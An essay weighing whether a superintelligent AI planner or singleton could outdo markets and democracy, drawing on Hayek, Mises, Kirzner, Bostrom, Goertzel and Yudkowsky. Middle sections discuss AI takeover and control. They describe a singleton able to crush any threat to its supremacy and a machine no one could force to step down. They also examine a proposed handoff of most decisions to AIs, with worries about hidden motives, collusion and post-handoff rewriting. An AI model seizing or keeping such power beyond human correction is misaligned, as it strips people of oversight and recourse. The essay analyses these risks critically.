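Companies were moving decisions to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies had a computer system that forecast how many customers would come to each shop. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the system told staff when to mix dough, when to bake, which cookies to push, whether to call in extra workers and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, who co-founded the company, said that a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it.

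Walmart did something similar on a far larger scale. From 1987 a satellite network connected its shops to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where staff could see each product's sales as they happened. By 1991 its Retail Link system automatically generated restocking orders for each shop and shared live sales data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters decided which products each shop would carry and how many.

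These cases show that a shop manager's knowledge of her customers can lose much of its value once a central computer has the sales records. But both companies still had market prices and profits to guide them, and Walmart's suppliers and customers could go to other retailers. The cases therefore don't show that the centre can do without a market.

A firm's mistakes also do less damage than a national planner's. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, accept that managers struggle with incomplete and misleading data, as planners would, but note that a manager's decisions affect less of the economy. If Walmart overestimates the demand for garden chairs, it sells off the extras cheaply and orders fewer next year. If a national planner misjudges how much steel the mills are making, the error enters the plan for everything that contains steel, and the planner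 then gets misleading data from those factories. Markets waste plenty as well. Only about half of the American businesses that started in 2012 lasted five years. Gmeiner and Harper argue that markets have done better than planners because unprofitable businesses close, and that an AI planner would need its own way of detecting and stopping waste.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to the growth of large retailers. The four biggest in America had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have more than 40% today. The share of retail sales and employment in shops that belong to no chain fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. They also cite research that finds that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger. This evidence fits their theory, but market share only indirectly measures where people make decisions, since a big company can give its local managers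 a lot of freedom. Four competing companies are also much less centralised than a single planner.

### What might stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some decisions might stay where they are. In September 2025 they thought people were still better at folding laundry, reading faces, learning from a few examples and handling rare cases, such as unusual medical scans. They expected this advantage to shrink, so it is a weak basis for an argument about superintelligence. But even if a more skilled AI may be able to learn a rare disease from two examples, it can't know that a particular patient stopped taking her tablets on Sunday unless someone or something observes it.

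No amount of intelligence makes signals travel faster than light. Drones in combat and computers that trade shares may have to react within milliseconds, so it can be better to make their decisions on the spot. Delays between planets are much longer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the round trip between Earth and Mars at about 4 to 21 minutes, though these figures fit a one-way signal better. Either delay is long enough that a rover has to steer itself. On Earth this limit matters much less. Light crosses a city 30 kilometres wide in a ten-thousandth of a second, which is fast enough for any decision about bread. A ruler could also station its own machines locally and give them all the same goal, so that decisions would be made on the spot without anyone else having a say in them.

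Contracts would remain incomplete even if machines ran everything, because a system of AIs creates new situations as fast as its designers can plan for earlier ones. Local machines may therefore need the authority to act when something unforeseen happens.

The last limits are choices. Competition law can stop mergers, privacy law can keep data apart, and people may insist on a human judge or pilot even when a machine would do better. In the abstract of their published chapter, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say only that AI "can shift" control to the centre, and they mention choices and conditions that can still favour decentralisation. In his column, Acemoglu wrote that he thought Google and Microsoft were already centralising information and that a large share of humanity might soon get its information from a single model. He thought keeping decisions dispersed might therefore require more regulation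 of markets, whereas Hayek's followers had wanted less.

### One AI that knows what everyone knows

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by the Cosmos Institute, argues that an AI, unlike any individual or group, can embody "the preferences and knowledge of many or even all humans".

An AI trained on the writing of millions of people can draw on far more knowledge than any one of them has, but much of what a planner needs was never written down. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, give the example of someone who keeps hearing from neighbours that their street needs a coffee shop. A superintelligent corporation could miss this if nobody had typed it anywhere. Drago and Laine also find that language models tend towards a bland average of what is online, and they plan to build models trained on one person's knowledge and loyal to that person instead.

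They expect AI to make central planning easier and more effective. But they think that to plan thoroughly, a planner would need a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person and perhaps a probe in every brain. That would turn the fast ruler into the observing ruler, and many people would refuse to accept such surveillance.

Better sensors would not fully answer their other argument, which is about how people come to know different things. People with different aims take up different activities, make different friends and walk down different streets, so each comes across facts that the others miss. The neighbour learned about the coffee shop because she was chatting on her doorstep for reasons of her own. If a planner assigned everyone's work and supplied what it presumed they wanted, people would make fewer such discoveries for its microphones to pick up. An AI could send out many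 copies of itself on different errands, but it would have to choose the errands, and it might not think of the ones that would have turned up something new. It could instead learn from what people find when they are left free to pursue their own aims, but then many of the decisions would stay with them.

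## The case for one ruler over many rival powers

Even someone who thinks no planner could match a market might want a single authority above everyone else to deal with conflict. Rival companies and countries can each act sensibly and still produce a result none of them wants.

### A thousand fish farms

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a lake with a thousand fish farms, each owned by a different company. In clean water, each farm would earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month.

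| Farms without a filter | Earnings of a farm without one | Earnings of a farm with one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

Whatever the others do, a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he comes out $299 ahead. If all thousand farmers switch off their filters, each earns nothing, although each would have earned $700 if they had all kept them on. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma with many players. If each farm had a superintelligent adviser that cared only about that farm's profit, every adviser would recommend switching off the filter.

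A voluntary pact doesn't solve the problem, because each farmer does best when everyone else keeps to the pact and he doesn't. An authority could solve it by fining any farm without a working filter $300 a month. Switching off the filter would then cost a farmer $1 instead of gaining him $299, so everyone would filter and nobody would pay the fine. The authority would have to know roughly what filters cost and what harm the waste does, and to see whether each filter was running. It wouldn't need to know what the farms feed their fish or what trout will sell for next week, so Hayek's knowledge problem hardly applies.

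Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that his pessimism weakens if we assume 95% instead. But farmers who were 95% selfish would still pollute this lake without an authority to stop them. Suppose a farmer counts a dollar that somebody else loses as five cents of his own. His waste costs the other farms $999, which he counts as about $50, but he gains $299 by not filtering it. He would filter only if he counted other people's dollars at about 30 cents or more.

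Repetition helps more. The farmers face the same choice every month, so they could agree that if anyone switches off a filter, all of them will do so from the next month on. A farmer who cheated would gain $299 once and then lose $700 every month. That should keep a patient farmer honest, though one broken filter might trigger the threat and ruin the whole lake. But the threat is useless if the first betrayal leaves nobody able to retaliate. A country that gets a weapon that can disarm all the others need not fear retaliation, and the case for a single ruler is strongest for dangers of this kind.

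### Bostrom's singleton

A government can fine fish farmers, but countries have no government above them. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a world order that would have one, called a singleton. A singleton must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code whose followers favour one another so strongly that everyone else finds it worthwhile to join.

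Bostrom thought independent powers might be unable to avoid certain dangers. Arms races are costly even if they never lead to war, and future weapons might kill everyone. Rival groups might use up the resources of space in a race to colonise it. One state or small group might get a decisive lead in technology, perhaps by building the first superintelligence, and use that lead against everyone else. Such a group could become a singleton, a possibility Bostrom discussed further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. But he thought a singleton created before anyone gained such a lead might share the benefits more fairly.

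He also worried about what competition does to people over the long run. Alexander illustrated this with an island of rats that spend their days making art until the island fills up. After that, rats that give up art to look for food have more young, and eventually no rat makes art. Alexander named this kind of process Moloch, after the god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. A singleton could stop it by changing which behaviour succeeds.

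It is uncertain how much value competition would destroy. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute replied in *Moloch* that optimisation need not destroy everything we value. Competition removes only what puts a competitor at a disadvantage. A company whose owners love art survives if its costs are no higher than its rivals'. People who want there to be art in a thousand years have as much reason to gather resources now as people who care only about winning.

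Technologies that let a few people do enormous damage make a better case for a singleton. Suppose a million people could each make a deadly virus at home, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in any year. The chance that at least one of them would release it would be about 63% a year. Friendly relations between governments wouldn't lower that risk. Every government would have to police its own territory, and one that refused would leave everyone exposed.

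A singleton could leave people alone in nearly everything else. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligent one might be almost undetectable in daily life and act as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions such as security. Bakers would still decide how many loaves to bake, and manufacturers would still use less tin when its price rose. The AI would step in only when somebody started building a weapon. Mises's objection does not apply to such a ruler, because machines and materials would still have owners who trade them.

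Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. But that trend has so far produced about two hundred sovereign states, and a single authority that none of them can overturn would be a big step further.

### What the ruler would do

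Alexander wanted to install a "Gardener" over the entire universe who would optimise for human values. This is a far bigger job than that of Bostrom's enforcer, which needs only a list of things to prevent. The Gardener would need something like the complete scale of values that Hayek thought no planner could have.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more limited ruler, which he called an AI Nanny. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he wondered whether it might be humanity's best path to a Singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence) that reflects our values. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he gave the Nanny mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance. It would hold off the Singularity, either forever or until people understood how to make it go well. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, the Nanny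 would also block any technology that might hinder it, reinterpret its goals when people asked, and hand control to another AI at a fixed time.

The same entry reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who thought that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming an AI that is safe at any level of intelligence. If they are right, the Nanny can't give people much extra time to solve those problems.

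Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, proposed in 2004 that an AI should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. If most people in the city wanted to ban a vaccine because of a false rumour, the AI would not ban it, because they would drop the demand if they knew the facts. If some people would still oppose the vaccine on religious grounds, however much they learned, their wishes would differ from their neighbours', and the AI would have less basis for acting. How much such a ruler could do depends on how far people's wishes would converge.

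### Two arguments from 2026

Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argued in a personal guest post there that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions (*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, June 2026). On this view, AIs could be wiser and kinder than people because their designers can aim for those qualities, which evolution did not. They could also decide fast enough to keep up with a world that AI is changing quickly.

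These AIs would have to change their values in response to moral argument. Nearly all past societies made terrible moral mistakes, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. An AI that preserved today's values would preserve our mistakes. The AIs should find and act on moral truths if there are any. Otherwise, they should act like a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to the number of people who would hold it after careful reflection.

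The post sets conditions for the hand-off. People would first need strong evidence that the AIs were not hiding other motives. The AIs would need stable preferences and a record of good decisions in smaller jobs, such as running a company. An early hand-off should ideally include a legal way for people to take back control. The AIs might leave people in charge of the solar system and decide only what happens to the rest of the universe. The hand-off need not create a single ruler, since people could hand over power by giving political rights to AIs that later outnumber human voters.

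Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping people in charge with AIs as their advisers, because giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve his play. The comparison works when people and AIs want the same thing, and in chess everyone agrees on what counts as winning. But a person might veto an AI's plan because she disagrees with its aim, and the AI's skill at carrying out plans doesn't show that its aim is right.

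A reader commenting on the post at Forethought warned that companies and states can rewrite an AI's mind in a way they cannot rewrite a person's, so anyone who gained that access after the hand-off would control every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AIs under the influence of companies or states presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and so wouldn't qualify for the hand-off. The reader replied that a company could build virtuous AIs, wait for people to hand over power, and then rewrite them. As a safeguard, the post proposes requiring AIs from several companies to agree on a plan, with investigators checking for collusion. That would make a takeover harder, but the investigators would have to stay independent of both the AIs and the companies for as long as the arrangement lasted.

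The other argument is that one person or a small group should command an obedient superintelligence. Its premises are that most people wish others more good than harm, and that past rulers did much of their damage because they feared rivals, wanted scarce resources or believed flatterers. On this view, a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and could get the truth whenever he asked. Over decades he might also become a better person. If many people commanded such AIs instead, each could invent new weapons, and preventing this would require surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold supreme power anyway.

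This argument is stronger in its comparison with many armed rivals than in its claim about the ruler's character, which is a guess because no ruler has ever had power that was both total and secure. The people who win a race to control a superintelligence are also unlikely to be typical. And a ruler who could easily learn the truth may not ask for it, or may not care, as Stalin's use of what he knew about Ukraine's grain suggests.

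### When the highest authority is wrong

Suppose any ruler has a 5% chance of being cruel. If twenty countries of equal size each have their own ruler, about one of them will be cruel on average. If one ruler governs all twenty, there is a 5% chance that everyone lives under cruelty. The expected number of victims is the same at first, but it soon becomes higher under the single ruler. Bostrom pointed out that people can leave a badly run state, that its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, and that their success gives its reformers a model. Nobody can leave a singleton, a single power that governs the whole world, and Bostrom added that improved surveillance and mind control might make it permanent.

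As a partial remedy, he suggested that a good singleton keep a variety of societies within it. This would help the singleton notice which policies work, if it wanted to know. But the variety wouldn't protect anyone if the singleton's goals were wrong, because the societies would exist only with its permission.

An authority with narrow powers might not keep to them. Yudkowsky has argued that someone may need to use AI for one drastic act that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is burning all the GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what else someone with that ability could do. An authority that can find and destroy every such chip on Earth could presumably also find its critics. Even Bostrom's subtle enforcer must be able to defeat any internal threat to its supremacy, including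 a peaceful movement to abolish it.

Defenders can reply that a machine need not share the failings of human officials. Bostrom warned against assuming that a singleton would micromanage or try to expand its powers as large bureaucracies do. Goertzel's Nanny must step down on a set date. But such a limit holds only if the designers built the machine correctly, since by then nobody could force it to comply.

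### Bargaining instead of a ruler

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) proposes giving everyone an AI agent that bargains for them. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, wrote it in a personal capacity. He built on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap enough. Bargaining is usually too expensive because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce the deal, but AI could do most of that work at very low cost.

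Suppose a child on your street has asthma. Your agent asks a high price for letting a diesel lorry through, and the lorry's agent either pays you and your neighbours or reroutes the lorry. If a woman in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents let her through for free. No planner has to know about the asthma or the birth. Others share Krier's premise. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce the costs of making deals. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisages agents that negotiate and check compliance for us. The Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment in which attendees' agents propose dinners and negotiate community decisions.

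On Alexander's lake, the agents could draft a contract under which each farm filters only if all the others do. A farmer who believed that his refusal would end the deal would sign, because he would earn $700 instead of nothing. But if he alone refuses, the other 999 can still earn $699 each by filtering without him. He may expect them to do so and refuse in order to earn $999. Making bargaining easier doesn't remove that temptation. Krier recognizes the same problem in property disputes, where one homeowner can demand an absurd price for agreeing to a new building. One of his remedies is to charge people a regular fee in proportion to the price they claim, but somebody has to be able to collect it.

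A reader commenting on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute objects that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system and bribe whoever enforces the rules. Krier would have the state or charities pay for a basic agent for anyone who can't afford one. That would help a poor family bargain with a delivery company, though perhaps not with a company whose agent is a superintelligence.

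Krier wants the state to enforce contracts, define basic rights and stop people who can't be bargained with, such as someone who intends to release a pathogen. Within a country, that is close to what Bostrom's subtle enforcer would do, and both would leave everyday choices to individuals. They differ over whether the whole world needs such an enforcer. Two countries racing to build a decisive weapon could have their agents negotiate a treaty in seconds, and AI might make cheating much easier to detect. But without an authority above them, the treaty would last only as long as each country could respond to cheating before the other finished the weapon.

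## The case that markets create the knowledge a planner would need

Bostrom's enforcer and Krier's bargaining agents would both let bakers decide what to bake, whereas a planner would decide for them. Economists of the Austrian school, such as Mises and Hayek, think a planner would decide badly however intelligent it was.

Critics of central planning give four reasons why a planner would lack the knowledge that markets provide. A planner would have no market prices for machines and materials, because nobody would trade them. The facts it needs are scattered and change quickly. People can't put much of what they know into words. And some facts come to exist only when somebody risks resources on an idea and other people respond. Martinelli calls such objections a family of arguments, and a superintelligence that could see everything would overcome some of them much better than others.

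### Learning from profit and loss

Kantorovich's shadow prices gave planners a reply to Mises, since planners could use them to price plywood that nobody trades. But through trade, people also learn whether they used the plywood well. Boettke, Candela and Truitt explain in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024) that a producer who makes a profit learns that she moved resources to where people value them more, and one who makes a loss learns the opposite. If the losses continue, she runs out of money to buy materials and has to stop, even if nobody orders her to.

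Shadow prices also depend on which methods the planner knows about. The furniture factory had 100 hours of labour and 70 sheets of plywood. Its best plan was 40 chairs and 30 tables, and an extra sheet of plywood was worth 1 point. Suppose a joiner could make a table in an hour and a half instead of two hours, but has never tried. The best plan would then be 66 tables and one chair, for 333 points instead of 270. Three sheets of plywood would be left over, so an extra sheet would be worth nothing. The planner would still price it at 1 point, which is correct only for the methods it knows.

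Market prices wouldn't reflect the untried method either, but a market would reward the joiner for trying it. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, think shadow prices could guide him just as well. An hour of labour was worth 2 points under the old plan, so he could see that saving half an hour per table was worth 1 point. Austrian economists object that planners can't tell which of the many workable methods are economical. Dapprich and Greenwood reply that if the planner lists all the methods it knows, the calculation picks out the economical ones.

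Dapprich and Greenwood leave open why the joiner would experiment, though they suggest that extra consumer goods might persuade him. Mises's objection is therefore weaker than he thought. A planner can price the things it knows how to use, but it needs a way to find the uses and methods it has missed.

### Scattered facts and unspoken skills

The objection an observing ruler could answer most clearly is Hayek's 1945 claim that the facts a planner needs are scattered and soon out of date. The ruler would know about an empty lorry as soon as the driver did, and it could change the plan quickly. According to Dapprich and Greenwood, Paul Cockshott projected that a modern supercomputer could plan five years of production for 200 million products in 22 minutes. So far, such planners have calculated plans only for small test economies, but even if the full calculation took fifty times as long as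 projected, the ruler could make a new plan every day.

Tacit knowledge is a harder case. Self-driving cars show that a machine can learn a skill nobody can fully describe, but Polanyi was also interested in how scientists recognise a problem worth working on. Boettke and colleagues explain his view with an old paradox. If you know what you are looking for, you have no problem to solve, and if you don't, you can't expect to find it. Polanyi's answer was that people can recognise things they could not have described beforehand, just as someone doing a jigsaw may recognise the right piece when they see it. Boettke and colleagues think entrepreneurs rely on the same ability, and conclude that if fewer people make an economy's decisions, they will spot fewer problems and solutions.

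The Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager meeting a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. The manager senses that something is wrong, perhaps from his posture or the rhythm of his speech, but she couldn't list the signs. A computer might learn them from recordings. The institute objects that somebody has to decide what to record, and might keep the transcript but leave out the handshake. This objection applies to a bank's database, but it is much weaker against a ruler that records everything.

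The manager also chooses her questions and tone, and she learns things from the owner's reactions that a silent observer would miss. To learn as much, the ruler would itself have to hold the meeting. An AI that can talk to millions of people at once could do that, so it might overcome Polanyi's objection as well, provided it took part in people's business.

### Noticing what nobody was looking for

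Israel Kirzner, an economist at New York University, argued that a planner could not get all the information it lacks by searching for it. In *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*, Kirzner (1984) imagined someone who needs to speak to a certain person and starts searching for the telephone number. The number may already be on a list beside the telephone, or the other person may be in the same room, or may be the wrong person to ask. A perfectly planned search for the number would reveal none of this, because the searcher doesn't know what he has overlooked.

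A central planner has the same trouble on a larger scale, since it would have to know where to look in a whole economy. In a market, people can profit from noticing other people's mistakes. If apples sell for 1 in one town and 2 in the next, anyone who notices can buy them in the first town and sell them in the second. Kirzner therefore thought markets work largely because inaccurate prices give alert people something to gain, and he rejected the common view that they work because prices are accurate.

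In another of Kirzner's stories, retold by the Cosmos Institute, a mother can't calm her teething child until a travelling salesman sells her a colourful toy for five dollars. Then she sees that the toy is only marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had never acted on them. Kirzner distinguished between knowing a fact and acting on it in a note called *Information-Knowledge and Action-Knowledge*. According to Mises Wire's *Kirzner on Knowledge vs. Information*, he complained that economists who study advertising nearly always assume that people who learn a fact will use it.

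The Cosmos Institute takes the story to show that a planner with every fact in the economy could still lack the alertness to use them. But the story is a poor example of something a machine can't do. An AI that knew what was in the kitchen could go through thousands of combinations of household objects, including marbles in a clear container. The mother was tired and distracted, which a superintelligence would not be. Like entrepreneurs, it would still have gaps in its knowledge that it wasn't aware of, but it could set aside some resources for trying things it had no particular reason to expect to work.

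The AI could not know for certain from the contents of the kitchen whether the child would like the toy, so somebody had to give it to the child to find out.

### Facts that do not exist yet

Hayek's central argument in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a lecture he gave in German in 1968, is that competition between firms uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused, including which things are worth making at all. He compared it to sports contests and poetry prizes, which nobody would hold if they already knew who would win. The usual economic models start from a list of scarce goods, and so assume that competition has already shown which goods are scarce.

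The Cosmos Institute's main example is the Sony Walkman. Sony co-founder Akio Morita noticed that people took large stereos to the beach and listened to music in their cars. He wanted to sell a small portable tape player that couldn't record. Sony's surveys consistently suggested that nobody would want one, and the rest of the company objected. Morita launched it anyway in 1979, and it changed how people listened to music. The Cosmos Institute concludes that Sony could not have come up with the Walkman by asking more customers what they wanted, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

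This is weaker evidence against a planner than it seems. Sony's surveys failed because people are bad at predicting whether they will like something they have never used. A ruler that could observe people directly would not need surveys. It could see the stereos on the beach that gave Morita his idea, and it might have had the same idea.

But no camera could have recorded in 1978 how many people would buy a Walkman, because none of them had made that choice yet. Nobody could count the buyers until someone put the machine on sale. Each person's choice would also depend on what others did. A shopper might wait for a rival firm's cheaper copy, or feel foolish wearing headphones in the street until other people did it.

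Boettke, in *The Wisdom of the Market* (2026), makes a similar argument about prices, which he says come out of real exchanges and don't exist beforehand for an algorithm to collect. He adds that AI can only use data from the past, and that an algorithm could hardly have predicted the market for social media influencers 20 years ago. But entrepreneurs don't have data from the future either. They act on a guess and see what happens, and Boettke doesn't explain why a planner couldn't do the same.

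Don Lavoie, an economist who revived the Austrian side of the debate in 1985, compared entrepreneurs to scientists, according to Boettke and colleagues. Both groups have conflicting ideas about the world, test them and learn from the results. Because nobody can predict what physicists will discover, nobody can sensibly direct all of physics towards discovering it, and Lavoie thought the same was true of a market.

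Disagreement among investors gives unusual ideas more chances to be funded. Suppose an odd idea has a 10% chance of convincing any one investor. If ten investors judge it independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will back it. If a planner uses ten copies of one AI that all judge alike, the chance is still 10%. A more intelligent AI may judge better, but copying it doesn't add independent judgments.

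Lavoie's comparison is awkward for the Austrians in one respect, because physicists don't settle their disagreements by buying and selling theories. Boettke and colleagues reply that universities use prices all the time. Universities do use them to buy microscopes and set salaries, but physicists don't use prices to decide which theory is right. The example of science suggests that discovery needs independent people who can act on ideas the majority rejects, but it doesn't show that those people must own the means of production.

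### How a planner could experiment

A planner could run trials, for example by making 5,000 portable players and offering them in one city to see who takes them. It would need spare factory time and citizens who are free to refuse. It would also have to charge something, since people will take almost anything that is free. A trial in one city still wouldn't show how record companies or parts makers would respond to a national launch.

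The planner would also have to decide which ideas to try. If one AI chooses them all, its blind spots will affect every trial. The planner could instead set up several AIs that see things differently and give each a budget. If it then lets the successful ones keep what they earn and outbid one another for machines without asking permission, it will have recreated a market for capital goods, with AIs as the investors. It can avoid this by keeping a veto, but then an AI with an unusual idea will again have to convince the planner.

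Another method is to let people choose among finished products. Dapprich proposes a version of Cockshott and Cottrell's scheme in which the planner compares what people pay with shadow prices instead of hours of work. This is nearly a market in consumer goods, which many socialists welcome. But Mises's original objection concerned machines and materials, which the planner would still allocate.

But shoppers can choose only from what is on the shelves. The economist Robert Murphy argued that a planner would have to consider infinitely many possible products, including holidays on Mars. Dapprich and Greenwood report that Cottrell and his colleagues replied that a finite number of entrepreneurs can't consider infinitely many products either. They add that engineers could develop things the planners had never thought of. That would help only if the engineers could get materials for ideas that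 no planner had yet approved. If they could get them by outbidding other engineers, there would again be a market in capital goods.

The planner could also simulate buyers by modeling each citizen and using the models to predict what people would buy. This would need no factories and no market while it ran, but the predictions would have to be right about products nobody had used. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 ideas are good, and the simulation correctly classifies 90% of both the good and the bad ideas. It will approve 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones, and the planner could tell them apart only by offering the products to real buyers.

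That would still help a great deal, because the planner would need 108 trials instead of 1,000 and would lose only one good idea. A superintelligence might do far better than 90%, and a more accurate simulation would need a smaller market to test it. But the planner could check the simulation's accuracy only against what real people chose, and would have to keep checking as their tastes changed and as they reacted to the plan.

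### Could a machine be an entrepreneur?

Some defenders of markets think a machine could never run such experiments well. Martinelli distinguishes agents that pursue goals they are given, such as AI, from those that set new ones, such as human entrepreneurs. When an entrepreneur decides to import copper, for instance, traffic in the Suez Canal starts to matter to her because of a goal she chose. Steven Phelan, quoted in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, similarly thinks a machine makes a poor entrepreneur because it has no preference among outcomes until humans give it one.

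But Martinelli also says that entrepreneurs have a general aim, profit, and invent smaller goals to serve it. An AI with a general aim can do the same. If its owner told it to make a profit, it could decide to import copper, and traffic in the Suez Canal would then matter to it as well. Martinelli also assumes that AI with general, human-like intelligence is impossible, so his argument is of little use to anyone asking about a superintelligence.

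Even so, a machine that excelled at research could be poor at choosing products. If an AI tests a way to train a neural network, the result doesn't depend on whether anyone likes it, and the same test should give much the same result next month. The Walkman's value, by contrast, depended on people who were responding to Sony and to one another. Hayek made a similar contrast in 1968, when he argued that scientists mostly look for general facts that last, whereas competition turns up particular circumstances that soon pass.

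A superintelligence might learn to propose better products than people do, but it would still have to wait for people to decide whether they wanted them.

### Impossible, or only worse?

Defenders of markets disagree about how much they have proved. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) describes the view that it is "literally impossible" for a planner to foresee every price, quantity and innovation and so reproduce what a market would do. Martinelli also argues that planning is impossible in principle, and requires a planner to give each person in a town of 1,000 exactly the car, or anything else, that they would have chosen in a free market. A planner would fail this test even if it gave everyone a better car than any market would have offered, so it could fail and still serve people well.

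Others make weaker claims. Boettke and Candela (2023) argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* that better computing cannot replace competitive discovery. But in a passage quoted by Knowledge Problem, they say that Mises called only rational economic calculation under socialism impossible, never socialism itself. Phelan and Wenzel (2023) conclude in *Big Data, Quantum Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate* that even unlimited access to information would not solve the calculation problem, and that the market is "unlikely to be displaced" by something more centralised. The second conclusion is a forecast, which a superintelligence might prove wrong.

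Hayek conceded more to central planning than his followers usually mention. In a passage Martinelli quotes, he wrote that the idea of a planner determining prices by solving equations was not logically contradictory. In 1968 he granted that an economy could produce more than a market does if someone could enter into a computer all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire. But he objected that no known method could do this. He thought people should compare markets with other available methods, and believed history showed that societies that used competition discovered more.

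A superintelligence would be a new method, so history can't settle how it would compare with markets. Hayek also admitted that competition has considerable costs. Suppose a market tries 100 ideas and finds 5 successes, while a planner with good simulations tries 20 and finds 3. Each trial costs 1 million. If a success is worth 30 million, the planner comes out ahead, with a net gain of 70 million to the market's 50 million. If a success is worth 100 million, the market comes out ahead by 400 million to 280 million. The planner spends less on failed trials but misses two successes that nobody living under it would know about.

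Firms offer a way to test planning without imposing it on everyone. Boettke and colleagues describe an argument by the economists Piano and Rouanet, who treat each firm as a small planned economy. A firm grows until managing another activity costs more than buying the result from outside, and it needs money prices to compare the two. A national planner assumes that the right number of firms is one, but has no prices to check that assumption. If AI makes planning cheaper, firms that use it should grow at the expense of their rivals. The evidence would be imperfect, since a firm can also grow by suppressing competition. But if the experiment failed, the market would still exist, whereas the Cosmos Institute warns that a society that dismantled its price system might be unable to restore it.

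A planner would probably do best with goods whose uses everyone already knows, such as flour and electricity. But people's preferences differ even for necessities. Samothrakis thinks most people have similar priorities for needs such as food and shelter, but Boettke and colleagues reply that some want a bigger house and others a bigger garden, and that some would rather have cupboards than a dishwasher. Those differences are at least visible in what people choose now.

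Planning would be hardest for new goods. Hayek thought competition mattered most in countries with the most left to discover. If he was right, a superintelligence that kept inventing materials and machines would keep adding goods that it could not plan for until people had tried them.

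## The case for democracy over a wiser ruler

Even if a planner ran the city's economy as well as a market could, someone would still have to decide what the city should aim for. Some people defend democracy because they think many citizens together find better answers than one ruler. Others say that finding better answers doesn't give anyone the right to rule. A superintelligence threatens the first defence much more than the second.

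### Do many people decide better than one?

In 1785, the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved a result now called the *jury theorem*. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. (With three or more options, majorities can contradict one another.) Suppose the city has to decide whether an old dam is safe, and each voter has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. With three voters, the majority is right 65% of the time. With 101 voters, at least 51 have to be right, and the chance of that is

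P = Σ (k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k) ≈ 0.98,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. If each voter had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 2% of the time.

On these assumptions, even a superintelligence has little to offer. About 130 voters would match a ruler that was right 99% of the time, and a million voters would almost never be wrong. But real voters read the same newspapers and hear the same rumours. Suppose everyone usually has a 65% chance of being right, but on one question in five a false rumour cuts that to 40%. The average voter is still right 60% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 people is now right only about 80% of the time, and a million voters would do no better.

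The ruler could also treat votes as evidence. If everyone's errors were independent, the most accurate way to combine opinions would count an AI that was right 99% of the time as about 11 ordinary voters. The theorem therefore gives a wise ruler a reason to consult people, but the ruler could do so and keep the power to ignore their advice.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies on a different advantage of numbers. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, summarises her argument that people who think differently and talk a problem through do better than individual experts, however capable. At a dangerous crossing, an engineer might suggest brighter lamps, a bus driver might know that the low sun blinds drivers at five o'clock, and a parent might know that the children cross further down. The group's advantage lasts as long as nobody already has all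 those viewpoints. A superintelligence might think of the sun and the children's crossing place by itself, and Rost notes that Landemore's argument leaves open whether it covers a mind unlike any human group.

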